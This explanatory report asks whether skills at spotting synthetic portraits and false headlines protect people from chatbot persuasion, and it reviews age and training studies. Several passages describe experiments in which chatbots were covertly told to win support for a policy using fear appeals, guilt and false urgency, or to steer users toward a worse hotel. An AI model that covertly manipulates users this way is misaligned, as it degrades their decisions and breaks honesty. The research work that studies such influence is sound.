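# Do skills for spotting fake media protect people from persuasion by AI chatbots?

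## What the question asks and how it can be tested

Skills for spotting fake media include telling a synthetic picture from a photograph, judging whether a news story is true, and recognising manipulation techniques. People learn them through experience and teaching. Media literacy training teaches people to evaluate sources and claims, for example by checking what other sites say about a story. Prebunking uses games, videos or short texts to warn people about a manipulation technique and show them a weakened, refuted example in advance. Large language models, which power ChatGPT and other chatbots, can now change what people believe and choose through conversation. This report asks whether the older skills transfer to those conversations, meaning that a skill learned or measured in one setting improves performance in another. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*,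 note that the evidence for prebunking comes mainly from static media, so its value in conversation is unclear. Few experiments have tested transfer to chatbots directly, and most of those date from 2026.

The question concerns two situations that the same person might face. In the first, they judge whether a portrait is a photograph or the work of an image generator. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) studies this task with portraits from generators available in July 2025. In the second, they ask a chatbot about a policy under debate, and someone has secretly instructed the chatbot to win support for that policy. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) staged conversations like this at Google DeepMind. Participants in their policy task rated their view from 0 to 100, exchanged at least five rounds of messages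 with a model that had a covert goal, and rated their view again. A comparison group read static cards instead. The cards were also one-sided, so the comparison isolates what the chat added to one-sided information.

Any clues in the portrait are there from the start. The viewer knows what to look for because the question on the screen is whether the picture is real, and the answer is right or wrong. In a conversation about policy, the influence is spread over many replies, most of which may be accurate and useful, and nobody asks the user to judge any of them. The effect is a change in the user's rating, say from 45 to 58, and there is no correct rating to check it against. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* that a generative system can adjust its approach to what the user has just written, and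 that a long exchange can move someone in steps too small to notice. A user who raises an objection gets an answer to it, whereas a picture stays the same when a viewer doubts it.

In the portrait task, people only have to decide whether a machine made the image. Chatbot users usually knew from the first message that a machine was writing, and knowing this gives them no reason to accept or reject its argument. Protection would have to come from something else, such as a habit of checking claims, persuasion knowledge (awareness that someone is trying to influence you, and how), counterarguing (producing objections to a message, silently or aloud), or plain caution.

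### Discernment and response bias

A person who calls every picture fake will catch all the fakes, so caution is easy to mistake for skill. Researchers therefore distinguish between discernment, which is the ability to tell true or real items from false or fake ones, and response bias, which is a general tendency to answer "fake" or "real" regardless of the item.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to study the senses, can also describe how people spot fake portraits. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) gives a short account of it. Every picture gives the viewer some impression of fakeness. Fakes give a stronger impression on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap. The viewer settles on a cut-off and calls everything above it fake. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two sets, and the criterion, written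 c, is the position of the cut-off. A change in either one can raise the detection rate.

Both measures need only two proportions. A hit is a fake called fake, and a false alarm is a real photograph called fake:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −(z(hits) + z(false alarms)) / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means guessing. A c of 0 means no leaning toward either answer, and a negative c means a leaning toward "fake". The sign of c depends on what counts as a hit. Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026) use the same formulas for COVID-19 headlines in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, but they count a true headline called true as a hit. This reverses the sign of c without changing d′, so a positive c in their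 study means a leaning toward "false".

A class could judge a mix of real and synthetic portraits, take a lesson on the visual flaws of synthetic faces, and then judge a comparable new set.

| | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes called fake (hits) | 85% | 93% |
| Photographs called fake (false alarms) | 15% | 30% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.07 | 2.00 |
| Criterion, c | 0 | −0.48 |

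Before the lesson, z(0.85) is about 1.04 and z(0.15) is about −1.04. Their difference, calculated before rounding, gives a d′ of 2.07, and their sum is 0, so c is 0. After the lesson, z(0.93) is about 1.48 and z(0.30) is about −0.52, which gives a d′ of 2.00 and a c of −0.48. The class catches more fakes because it has moved its cut-off for calling an image fake, but it tells fakes from photographs no better than before.

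A study that showed the class only fakes would report a gain of eight percentage points. It would miss the genuine photographs that the lesson leads the class to reject, and there are more of these errors when fakes are rare. In a feed of 1,000 pictures with 100 fakes, the lesson leads the class to catch 8 more fakes and reject 135 more genuine photographs. *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* (Guay, Berinsky and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument about news. True stories far outnumber false ones on social media, so a lesson that lowers belief in both can do more harm than good, even though a test with only false stories would score it as a success. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) concludes that a popular prebunking game often makes players more sceptical of all headlines and does not usually make them better at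 telling true from false.

Researchers disagree about how to score discernment. Guay and colleagues describe the usual measure as the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false ones. Seabrooke and colleagues object that this difference still mixes skill with a leaning towards one answer. In the imaginary class, for example, the raw gap between hits and false alarms falls from 70 points to 63, and about five of those seven points come from the moved cut-off. *Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations* (2022) contains a similar warning about percentage correct in judgements of faces. When participants answer on a rating scale, Seabrooke and colleagues compute hits and false alarms at every point of the scale, plot one against the other, and take the area under the curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

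For political material, Gawronski, Nahon and Ng, in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, also consider myside bias, the tendency to accept claims that fit one's existing beliefs more readily than claims that do not. They measure it as the difference in c between uncongenial and congenial items, and they report that it can vary independently of d′. Someone can therefore be good at telling true from false overall and still accept claims too readily when they suit their side.

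### The same standard in a conversation

Guay and colleagues count an intervention as effective when it lowers belief in false content more than belief in true content. By the same standard, a good defence against chatbots reduces movement toward misleading claims more than movement toward accurate ones. Suppose that people with no preparation move 10 points toward a chatbot's position, whether its claims are accurate or misleading. After one lesson, they move 4 points in either case. After another, they move 4 points when the claims are misleading and 9 when they are accurate. The two lessons would look equally good in an experiment whose chatbot only made misleading claims, but people who took the first would also be less persuaded by a chatbot that was correcting a mistake about their medication.

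This standard is hard to apply to policy opinions because they don't come with a fact-checker's verdict, as headlines do. A researcher can check a chatbot's individual claims, but the chatbot can still push someone a long way with true statements chosen from one side. Consumer choices are easier to judge. In one task designed by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, a chatbot praised a hotel that had worse ratings and a higher price than the alternative, and participants could look both up. Choosing the praised hotel counted as compliance, which means doing what the AI steered the person toward, whether or not they noticed. The compliance rate in that experiment covers only the steered decisions, so a fall in it could reflect either better judgement or a new reluctance to take any advice from the chatbot.

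### Persuasion and manipulation

A good defence has to let sound arguments through, so the kind of influence matters. El-Sayed and colleagues define persuasion broadly, as influence on beliefs or actions that a person could in principle resist. It includes both rational persuasion, which provides relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. They treat deception, which means planting false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" more narrowly, for reasons that people can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as separate.

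Many accounts add that manipulation is covert. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) says that it often hides the influencer's intentions or uses emotional weak points to get around deliberate scrutiny. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers have produced counterexamples to the claim that manipulation must be covert, and that the whole distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and shames the client about their body in the same session.

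The kind of influence also doesn't determine whether a person ends up worse off. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, which occurs in any attempt to get around someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the attempt works and leaves the person worse off. Rational persuasion can have bad outcomes too. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who follows sound advice to feed a child a nutritious meal, not knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

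The distinction matters for media skills because several of them depend on recognizing signs of manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues checked their model's replies on policy for eight such signs, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. When they instructed the model to use manipulative cues, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one. When they gave it the same covert goal but told it not to deceive or invent anything, 8.8% did. Both versions changed more people's beliefs on policy than the one-sided cards did, with no significant difference between the two. In the parallel tasks on investment and health, the instruction to manipulate did raise some measures of belief change. On policy, at least, a person trained to notice fear-mongering and false urgency would have found little to notice in the milder version, even though it also changed beliefs. The experiment included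 no one with such training, so how they would have fared is an inference.

### Testing for transfer

Psychologists call transfer near when the new setting closely resembles the old one and far when the two share little. Someone who practises on one set of portraits and then does better on unfamiliar portraits shows near transfer, while resisting a persuasive chatbot after the same practice would be far transfer. Most cases lie between. Applying a habit of checking news claims to a chatbot that misstates a news event is nearer transfer than applying it to one that flatters its user. Even near transfer needs its own evidence. Many of the prebunking game studies that Seabrooke and colleagues reviewed showed players the same headlines before and after the game, and improvement on familiar headlines is weak evidence of improvement on new ones.

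Researchers can look for transfer to chatbots by comparing individuals, by training people, or by comparing groups such as the young and the old.

One way to test the question is to measure the same people on both skills and check whether those who are better at spotting fake news also resist a chatbot more. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people work through two tasks with a chatbot that tried to steer them, then gave them a 20-item test of telling real news from false. Better scorers flagged slightly more of the manipulative messages (a correlation of .19, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), but they complied about as often as everyone else (−.07). This suggests that people who notice more manipulation don't necessarily resist it more, but the evidence is weak. The analysis was exploratory, and because the news test came last, the chat could have affected the scores. With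 150 people, the 95% margin of error around −.07 runs from roughly −.23 to .09, so a modest protective link is still possible. Even a strong correlation would not show that the news skill itself protects people, because good news judges may be better educated or more reflective, and either trait could make them harder to steer.

Training experiments deal with that problem by assigning people at random to a lesson in, say, judging headlines, and then measuring how far a chatbot moves them. Because assignment is random, any difference between the groups beyond chance comes from the lesson. The experiment does not identify which part of the lesson mattered. It can show whether the lesson taught judgement or only wariness, but only if some of the chatbot's claims are accurate. In several of the game studies the comparison group played Tetris, but Seabrooke and colleagues argue that it should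 see the same material in the same game format, without the training. The choice of test items can even create a result. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* warns that when false items look true and true items look doubtful, a shift in bias alone can look like a benefit.

If a training experiment finds no effect on the chat, the result is ambiguous unless the lesson is shown to have worked on its own task. People may have learned nothing about headlines, for example. Even if they did learn, they may lack a skill that fits conversation, or not think to use it because nobody in a chat asks them to judge what they read. What the experiment tests also depends on the content of the lesson. Two of the groups in the *AI Watchdog* experiment read a briefing on manipulative chatbot behaviour before they chatted, so their results are evidence about teaching people about AI, but provide little evidence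 about whether skill with pictures or news carries over.

Comparing age groups is the easiest test, because many studies already record age. If one general ability lay behind both tasks, the age groups that are worse at spotting fake media should also be the ones that chatbots persuade most. If they aren't, that would be evidence against a shared ability. Finding the pattern would support the idea only weakly, because older and younger adults also differ in schooling, experience with the technology and trust, any of which could produce both gaps.

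The age gap in detecting fake media also varies. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, a study of manipulated video, older viewers were more likely to identify the one deepfake, by 3.3 percentage points for each additional ten years of age. That rate alone cannot show whether they were better at telling fake videos from real ones or just more suspicious of videos in general. Guay and colleagues stress that comparisons of young and old need true items as much as comparisons of lessons do.

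The answer can also depend on how influence is measured. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) followed 770 Italian adults through four weekly chats with a language model. Age was among the main predictors of how strongly participants held to their original arguments, with older people more convinced, and of how human the chatbot seemed to them. It was not a key predictor of how much they thought the conversation had changed their views, and trust in language models mattered most for that outcome. All of these measures are self-reports. Comparing the age gap in deepfake detection with the age gap in conviction could therefore lead to a different conclusion than comparing it with the age gap in reported opinion change.

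## Spotting synthetic images: age and training

To judge whether a picture is synthetic, a viewer can look for artefacts, the visible mistakes that image generators make. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) sort them into five kinds: anatomical (odd hands, eyes or teeth), stylistic (plastic-looking skin, detail too crisp to be real), functional (objects that could not work, garbled lettering on signs and logos), physical (shadows, reflections or perspective that contradict each other) and sociocultural (a scene that does not fit its period or culture).

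Viewers also go by their overall impression, which can mislead them. Face generators tend to reproduce the most common features in their training photographs, so their faces are often closer to average than real ones. Washburn, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When fakes feel real*, explain that people process average-looking faces easily and find them familiar and trustworthy. This may be why people sometimes judge synthetic faces to be more real than photographs, an effect psychologists call hyperrealism.

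### Accuracy by age

The most detailed evidence on age comes from *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*. Sunwhi Kim and Sunyul Kim ran this web experiment from August 2025 to January 2026 with 1,664 people aged 20 to 69. They took real portraits from Flickr-Faces-HQ, a public collection of photographs. To make the synthetic portraits, they gave each photograph to ChatGPT-4o and to Google's Imagen 3, asked for a prompt that would recreate it, and fed that prompt back to the same generator. Each participant judged 10 real and 10 synthetic portraits, one at a time, with no time limit and no feedback.

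On average, they got 85.2% right. Accuracy fell by 0.61 percentage points per year of age among people on phones and by 0.23 among people on computers, or about 24 and 9 points over four decades. These linear estimates don't show how the rate of decline varies with age. In *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the public data to calculate accuracy and d′ for each decade of age.

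| Age | Participants | Correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20s | 764 | 88.5% | 2.33 |
| 30s | 534 | 87.7% | 2.27 |
| 40s | 169 | 80.5% | 1.76 |
| 50s | 121 | 71.8% | 1.24 |
| 60s | 79 | 65.9% | 0.87 |

People in their 30s did almost as well as people in their 20s, but scores dropped steeply after that. Response bias was close to zero in every age group, so the decline reflects poorer discernment.

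The reanalysis also tested 19 AI models on the portraits. They scored between 58.3% and 92.8%, so the pictures were not trivially easy. The top model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (released in July 2026), scored higher than the average for people in their 20s.

The age gap may not be the same size in the general population. Kim and Kim recruited unpaid participants through online communities and social media, and rewarded them with a score and a humorous title. People in their 60s who volunteer for this are probably more at home online than most people their age. If so, the true gap would be wider, but the data cannot confirm this. Participants also chose their own device. A small screen may hide details that older people need to see, but phone users and computer users could differ in other ways, and few of the older participants used a computer. Among phone users in their 50s, women scored about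 8 points lower than men, and among those in their 60s, about 16 points lower. Younger women and men did not differ reliably.

The gap also depended on the generator. Phone users identified 88.3% of the Imagen 3 portraits and 79.9% of the ChatGPT-4o portraits as synthetic. Accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points per year of age on the ChatGPT-4o portraits, compared with 0.48 on the Imagen 3 portraits.

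Kim and Kim asked whether older people did worse because they were less confident or had seen less AI-generated material. More confident people and people with more exposure scored higher. Together, the two factors statistically account for roughly a fifth of the link between age and accuracy among phone users, and confidence accounts for most of that. However, participants rated their confidence after judging the portraits, so those who found the task hard may have felt less confident as a result. The result therefore does not show that boosting older people's confidence would make them more accurate.

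Participants also ticked the cues they had used. A painting-like look (69%) and texture (65%) were the most common, about half ticked feeling or intuition, and 43% ticked the eyes. After Kim and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and device, texture was the only visual cue associated with better scores, with a difference of 3.8 points. People who ticked the eyes or abnormal text did worse. The original analysis also linked a painting-like look to better scores, but a fault in the form had marked nearly every box for 202 participants, and without them the evidence for that cue is weak. The ticks are also self-reports, and people may not know which cues influenced their answers.

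### Why other studies find chance performance

In other experiments, people could barely do the task. Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, asked 2,203 University of Florida undergraduates (average age 19.6) to rate 200 faces on a scale from fake to real. The students did no better than chance. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, tested 165 people on pictures of men and women, and they got 54% right. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, found that untrained volunteers with ordinary face-recognition ability did worse than chance. They caught about 30% of the synthetic faces and had a d′ of about −0.5, which means they called real photographs fake more often than synthetic ones.

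Based on age alone, the Florida students should have matched the top row of the table. The most likely reason they didn't is the pictures they saw. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues made their fakes with StyleGAN2, and Gray and colleagues used its successor, StyleGAN3. Both are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates faces and a second learns to distinguish them from photographs, which trains the first to produce more convincing fakes. Both were trained on FFHQ, the collection of photographs that also supplied the real faces in these two experiments and in Kim and Kim's. Viewers in the two StyleGAN experiments therefore had to distinguish photographs from fakes modeled on the same collection. ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 are general-purpose generators, so their imitations of FFHQ portraits may be easier to spot.

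Researchers can also make the task harder by choosing which fakes to show. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues excluded faces with visible artefacts. Pavão ran each prompt through the image generator Midjourney several times and kept the most realistic results, reasonably assuming that people who post synthetic pictures do the same. People do better on more varied pictures, including full-length and group shots. *What you see is not what you get anymore* cites a study in which 50,444 participants recognised 76% of the synthetic images and 74% of the real ones.

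The clearest evidence that detection depends on the generator comes from *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (Rehman, Meier and colleagues, 2025). The same participants judged faces from StyleGAN2 and from a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Before any training, they caught about 25% of the StyleGAN2 faces and about 90% of the diffusion faces.

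The choice of real photographs also affects how well people spot synthetic faces. *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent* (Gauthier, 2026) paired ChatGPT-4o faces with poor-quality webcam photographs. Most participants could see a difference but labelled the two the wrong way round. They made this mistake more often when the same faces were paired by race and gender, which left the synthetic face's polish as the most obvious difference. In contrast, Kim and Kim's participants saw ChatGPT-4o portraits among good photographs and identified about four in five of the portraits. Scores such as 85% or 54% therefore depend on the pictures used as much as on the people judging them.

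The age gap also appears with pictures that are harder to judge. Washburn and colleagues showed StyleGAN2 faces and photographs to 61 adults aged 18 to 37 and 86 aged 60 to 89, who rated them in a brain scanner. Both groups rated the fakes as more real than the photographs, and the effect was stronger in the older group. In *Human perception of AI-generated post-treatment orthodontic facial images*, older viewers were more likely to mistake AI-enhanced pictures of dental results for real ones.

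Age matters less consistently for other media. Older viewers did better in one deepfake video study, and Washburn and colleagues cite an overview that found no consistent link between age and the detection of deepfake videos. *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, which used a mixture of material, found that adults did better than children, getting 59% right compared with 49%.

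Despite a common worry, the studies cited here do not show that young adults are especially overconfident about spotting synthetic images. The evidence for overconfidence concerns adults in general. Australian National University's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) describes an online test of 125 people and reports that most people believe they can spot AI-generated faces, although this is becoming harder. The Florida students, who were young and inaccurate, reported low confidence. In Kim and Kim's sample, more confident people tended to be more accurate.

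### What training changes

Teaching people about artefacts usually helps them catch more fakes, but part of the gain can come from calling more pictures fake. Rehman and colleagues had 184 people, most of them under 35, judge 16 faces. About half then had a lesson on typical artefacts and how to inspect a face region by region, while the others had a coffee break. Everyone then judged 16 more faces.

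After the lesson, the trained group caught 79% of the fakes, compared with 58% in the untrained group, but recognised only 63% of the real faces, compared with 78%. Overall, the trained group was 2.8 points more accurate, which could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Their average scores imply that d′ rose only from about 0.94 to 1.15 during the experiment, while c moved from 0.30 to −0.24, meaning that they began by leaning toward "real" and ended by leaning toward "fake". The imaginary class in the previous section changed in a similar way, but without the slight gain in skill.

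The lesson helped mainly with StyleGAN2 faces. Trained participants caught 25% of these before the lesson and 63% after it. They caught 89% of the diffusion faces before the lesson, which left little room for improvement, and 95% after it. Each participant saw only eight faces of each kind in the whole experiment, so these figures are rough.

Gray and colleagues tested a training session of about five minutes, in which participants saw examples of artefacts, such as a face with a single tooth in the middle, practised with feedback, and then saw the examples again. The trained and untrained groups were different people. Among the ordinary volunteers, d′ was −0.07 with training and −0.49 without it. Training also removed their bias toward answering "real".

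A second experiment in the same study ruled out response bias as the reason for the better scores. Participants saw a real and a synthetic face side by side and chose which was synthetic, so a general suspicion of pictures could not raise their scores. Ordinary volunteers got 48% right with training and 42% without. Training made them more discerning, but in both experiments it only raised their accuracy to the level of guessing.

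Kamali and colleagues report a better result. They tested 32 intelligence analysts working for the US government on 40 pictures before a half-hour lesson and 40 after it. The lesson included 50 synthetic images and seven real ones, and it warned the analysts not to rely on any single cue. The researchers report that accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from a baseline of 72% (95% confidence interval for the gain 2.7 to 15.4), with gains of 14.2 points on real photographs and a non-significant 4 points on synthetic images. That would mean the lesson made the analysts less suspicious of genuine pictures, the reverse of what Rehman and colleagues found.

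The paper's method for calculating these gains has a problem. One group of analysts saw picture set A before the lesson and set B after it, and the other group saw them in the opposite order. The 9 points are the interaction term of a regression, which measures how much more the second group improved than the first. Both groups took the lesson, so this difference could arise simply because set A was easier than set B. The average improvement across the two groups is a better estimate of the lesson's effect, and readers can calculate it from the published coefficients.

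| | Set A, then set B | Set B, then set A | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 72% to 73% | 68% to 78% | +5.5 points |
| Real photographs | 67% to 63% | 61% to 71% | +3 points |
| Synthetic images | 78% to 84% | 77% to 87% | +8 points |

Calculated this way, the gain is smaller and comes mostly from synthetic images, so the claim that the improvement came mainly from real photographs looks doubtful. The paper's own signal detection analysis, which averages over both groups, fits this reading. In that analysis, d′ rose by 0.36 and c moved slightly toward "synthetic", by an amount that could be chance. The analysts still seem to have become more discerning without rejecting more real photographs, which is a better outcome than Rehman and colleagues saw. The experiment had no untrained group, so practice may account for some of the gain.

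### Who is good at it without training

Gray and colleagues also tested super-recognisers, people who score far above average on face recognition tests. Without training, super-recognisers performed at chance on StyleGAN3 faces, which was still better than the ordinary volunteers. With training, their d′ was 0.74. Gray and colleagues reasoned that if super-recognisers already relied on artefacts, training about artefacts should help them less than it helped other people. It helped both groups about equally, which suggests that the super-recognisers' original advantage came from something else.

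The averageness of synthetic faces may be a factor. Dunn, White and colleagues report in *Too good to be true* on the same 125 people that the Australian National University describes. The synthetic faces were more average than the real ones, and the 36 super-recognisers outperformed a typical sample by 15% and a group of motivated, higher-performing volunteers by 7%.

In *Domain-general object recognition predicts human ability to tell real from AI-generated faces*, Vanderbilt University researchers Chow, McGugin and Gauthier (2025) developed the AI Face Test to measure how well individuals tell real faces from synthetic ones. To look for a broader ability behind this skill, they compared scores on the test with a general ability to recognise objects, which they estimated from what people's scores had in common across perception and memory tasks with familiar and unfamiliar objects. Vanderbilt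 University's *New study examines why some people can more easily detect AI imagery* reports that scores on the face test stayed stable when people took it again, and that other research has linked the same object ability to finding lung nodules in chest X-rays.

Object recognition predicted performance on the AI Face Test in two studies of 250 people each, with standardised coefficients of .49 and .40 (0 means no relation). The coefficient was about zero for face recognition in the first study and for intelligence in the second.

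The first study's main analysis left out people who failed attention checks, and its results depend on that choice. In a comparison sample that kept them, which differed in 32 of its 250 participants, the coefficient for object recognition fell from .49 to .17, while the one for face recognition rose to .16. The study therefore can't firmly separate skill with objects from skill with faces. The second study's results held up much better when careless participants were included, with coefficients of .36 for object recognition and .08 for intelligence.

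The abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Why Some People Are Naturally Better at Detecting AI Images*, attributes the advantage of better object recognisers to robust visual processing under difficult conditions, so they may not be better at finding artefacts. Gauthier's later work with webcam photographs suggests the same. Most people could see that the real and synthetic faces differed, but those with strong object recognition were more likely to work out which kind was synthetic. They seemed to combine several subtle features, while others relied on a single obvious one.

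These findings count against treating image detection as a sign of good judgement in general. A visual ability helped people on the AI Face Test, while intelligence, which might help someone find the weak point in an argument, made little difference.

### Why the cue matters

Artefacts vary between image generators, so a lesson about misplaced teeth and badly drawn hairlines is useful only while generators make those mistakes. Rehman and colleagues expect teachers will have to revise their guidelines as the technology changes.

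The cues that reveal a fake also depend on the medium. In research by Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, people did no better than chance on still faces but judged about two-thirds of videos correctly. According to the University of Florida's *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans*, they appeared to notice inconsistencies in movement, facial expression and timing, which a still picture cannot contain. Analytical thinking and internet skills were associated with better detection of the videos, so part of that skill may not be purely visual.

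A text conversation has no skin texture, shadows or hands to inspect, and readers have little else to go on. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* cites earlier studies in which adults, including members of Generation Z, were largely unable to tell AI-written text from human writing. Even the ability to tell them apart would help little in a chat with a system that the reader already knows is an AI, because how smoothly a sentence is written doesn't show whether its claim is true.

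Image training might still teach people to slow down. Ordinary volunteers in Gray and colleagues' first experiment took about 3.0 seconds per face with training and 1.6 without, and Pavão found that slower answers were more often correct. Taking longer over a chatbot's claims could also help, but only if the person uses the time to check them. Neither study included a conversation.

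## Judging false news: age and media literacy training

Readers can try to judge whether a news story is true by asking whether the claim is plausible, whether it fits what they already know, and whether the outlet is reliable. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, pooled the raw data from 31 experiments in the United States, in which 11,561 people judged whether headlines were true or false. Participants were right 68% of the time on average. They were better at telling true from false in experiments that displayed the headline's source.

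Prior knowledge is less dependable, because readers can mistake familiarity for knowledge. In the six experiments that measured familiarity, people were much more likely to call a headline true if they recognised it, but they were not reliably better at telling true headlines from false ones. Democrats and Republicans also tended to believe headlines that suited their side, whether or not they were true.

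### The Misinformation Susceptibility Test

Many researchers choose their own headlines, which makes it hard to compare scores across studies. To provide a standard test, Maertens, Götz and colleagues (2023) developed *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)*. They used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to generate thousands of false headlines modelled on existing questionnaire items about conspiracy theories and misleading posts. They took true headlines from outlets rated highly for accuracy and with little political slant, such as Reuters and the Associated Press. Misinformation researchers then cut the pool to 100 headlines, and 409 Americans judged them all. Maertens and colleagues kept the 10 false and 10 true headlines that best separated good judges from poor ones across a range of difficulty. They also made a version with eight headlines.

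People taking the MIST mark each headline as real or fake. The main score is the number of correct answers out of 20, so guessing earns about 10. The test also gives separate scores for real headlines, fake headlines, distrust (calling too many headlines fake) and naivety (calling too many real). A distrustful person who catches all 10 fakes but accepts only 4 real headlines scores 14, the US average. So does a naive person who accepts all 10 real headlines but catches only 4 fakes.

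The test shows only headlines, so people have to rely on plausibility and what they know. A headline's subject is often a good clue to whether it is true. Half of the false headlines accuse governments or big business of secret wrongdoing, such as spreading disease through the food supply. Seven of the ten true ones report public opinion, for example that US support for legal marijuana had held steady. A person could therefore do well just by distrusting conspiracy theories.

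MIST scores predict performance on some tests of false news better than on others. Maertens and colleagues found a correlation of .58 with a task on COVID-19 headlines, but only .26 with the *Go Viral!* set of misinformation items. Skill at judging one set of written falsehoods can therefore be a poor predictor of skill at judging another, and neither of these tests involved a chatbot.

### Age and analytical thinking

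Of the personal characteristics that Sultan and colleagues examined, analytical thinking, measured with short puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, had the strongest link with discernment. Its coefficient was 0.66, compared with 0.38 for age, and average sensitivity, the model's measure of discernment, was 1.19. Older and more analytical people were also more inclined to call any headline false, which partly explains why they caught more fakes. Formal education had no reliable link with discernment.

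Analytical thinking did not protect people from political bias. More analytical people had a slightly stronger tendency to believe headlines that suited their side, but Sultan and colleagues advise caution because the effect was small and other large studies have not found it.

Surveys using the MIST show a similar age pattern. The University of Cambridge's *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test* describes an April 2023 YouGov poll in which 1,516 US adults took the test. Only 11% of those aged 18 to 29 got more than 16 headlines right, compared with 36% of those aged 65 or older. A larger study, *Profiling misinformation susceptibility* (2025), covered 66,242 people in 24 countries. According to the University of British Columbia, Generation Z was among the more vulnerable groups, along with less educated, politically conservative and non-male participants, though ScienceAlert notes that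 the differences between groups were not huge. Participants submitted their own results and agreed to share them, according to PsyPost's *Gen Z and conservatives show higher misinformation susceptibility, large-scale study finds*, so they may not represent their countries or generations.

This is the reverse of the age pattern for synthetic portraits, which younger adults judged best. The two skills also seem to draw on different abilities. Intelligence made little difference on the AI Face Test, whereas people who reasoned well on the puzzles judged headlines better. The portrait and headline studies tested different people, so the comparison is rough, but it counts against the idea that one generation is better at spotting fake media in general.

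### Why older adults can judge better and share more

People over 65 are better than younger adults at telling true headlines from false ones, but they come across false information on social media more often and are more likely to share it, according to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association by van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025).

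Older users can be better at judging false stories and still share more of them, because sharing also depends on how many false stories a person sees. Suppose an older user sees 40 false stories a month and believes 30% of them, while a younger user sees 10 and believes 40%. If each shares half of the false stories they believe, the older user shares six and the younger user shares two.

People also share stories they don't believe, because they find them entertaining, expect approval from others or want to help their political side. Van der Linden and colleagues say that researchers have not yet explained the age pattern. They suggest that greater knowledge may help older adults judge headlines, while weaker digital skills, greater trust in news and less concern for accuracy in conversation may lead them to share more.

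Older people's advantage in judgement may also be smaller than it looks. Sultan and colleagues warn that older people who take part in online studies probably have better digital skills than most people their age. These skills may affect whether someone checks a story. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 405 people aged 55 to 74 in Hong Kong for *Digital divide in information verification among young seniors*. Those with more media and digital literacy were more likely to check information, both by asking people they knew and by consulting search engines, official organisations or fact-checkers. The survey cannot show whether literacy led people to check.

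### Tip lists

Media literacy training ranges from a page of tips to a course lasting months. *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* (Huang, Jia and Yu, 2024) combined 49 experiments with a total of 81,155 participants. It measured the effects of training in standard deviations (d), where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large. Training lowered belief in misinformation by 0.27, improved discernment by 0.76 and reduced sharing by 1.04. It worked better over several sessions than in one, and with college students than with adults recruited from online crowdsourcing platforms.

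These averages combine very different lessons, so someone given a short list of tips may not get the same benefit. Droog, Vermeulen and colleagues (2025) caution in their systematic review, *Combatting the Misinformation Crisis*, that media literacy training does not always have the desired impact.

In *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news*, Guess and colleagues (2020) tested a tip list that Facebook had promoted in 14 countries. One tip advised readers to be sceptical of headlines and warned that shocking claims that sound unbelievable probably are. Americans saw ten tips and Indians six. Participants then rated, from 1 to 4, the accuracy of real headlines from mainstream outlets and of false stories that had circulated online. The table shows the difference between people assigned to see the tips and people who were not.

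| | United States, online | India, online | India, face to face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 4,907 | 3,273 | 3,744 |
| Belief in false headlines | −0.20 | −0.13 | No clear effect |
| Belief in mainstream headlines | −0.05 | −0.07 | No clear effect |
| Gap between the two | +0.15 | +0.06 | No clear effect |
| Gap several weeks later | +0.05 | No clear effect | No clear effect |

In the United States, the gap was 26.5% wider with the tips, and the share of people who rated a false headline as accurate fell from 32% to 24%. In the Indian online sample, the gap was about 17% wider. About three weeks later, the American gain had shrunk to a third of its original size, and the Indian gain was no longer detectable.

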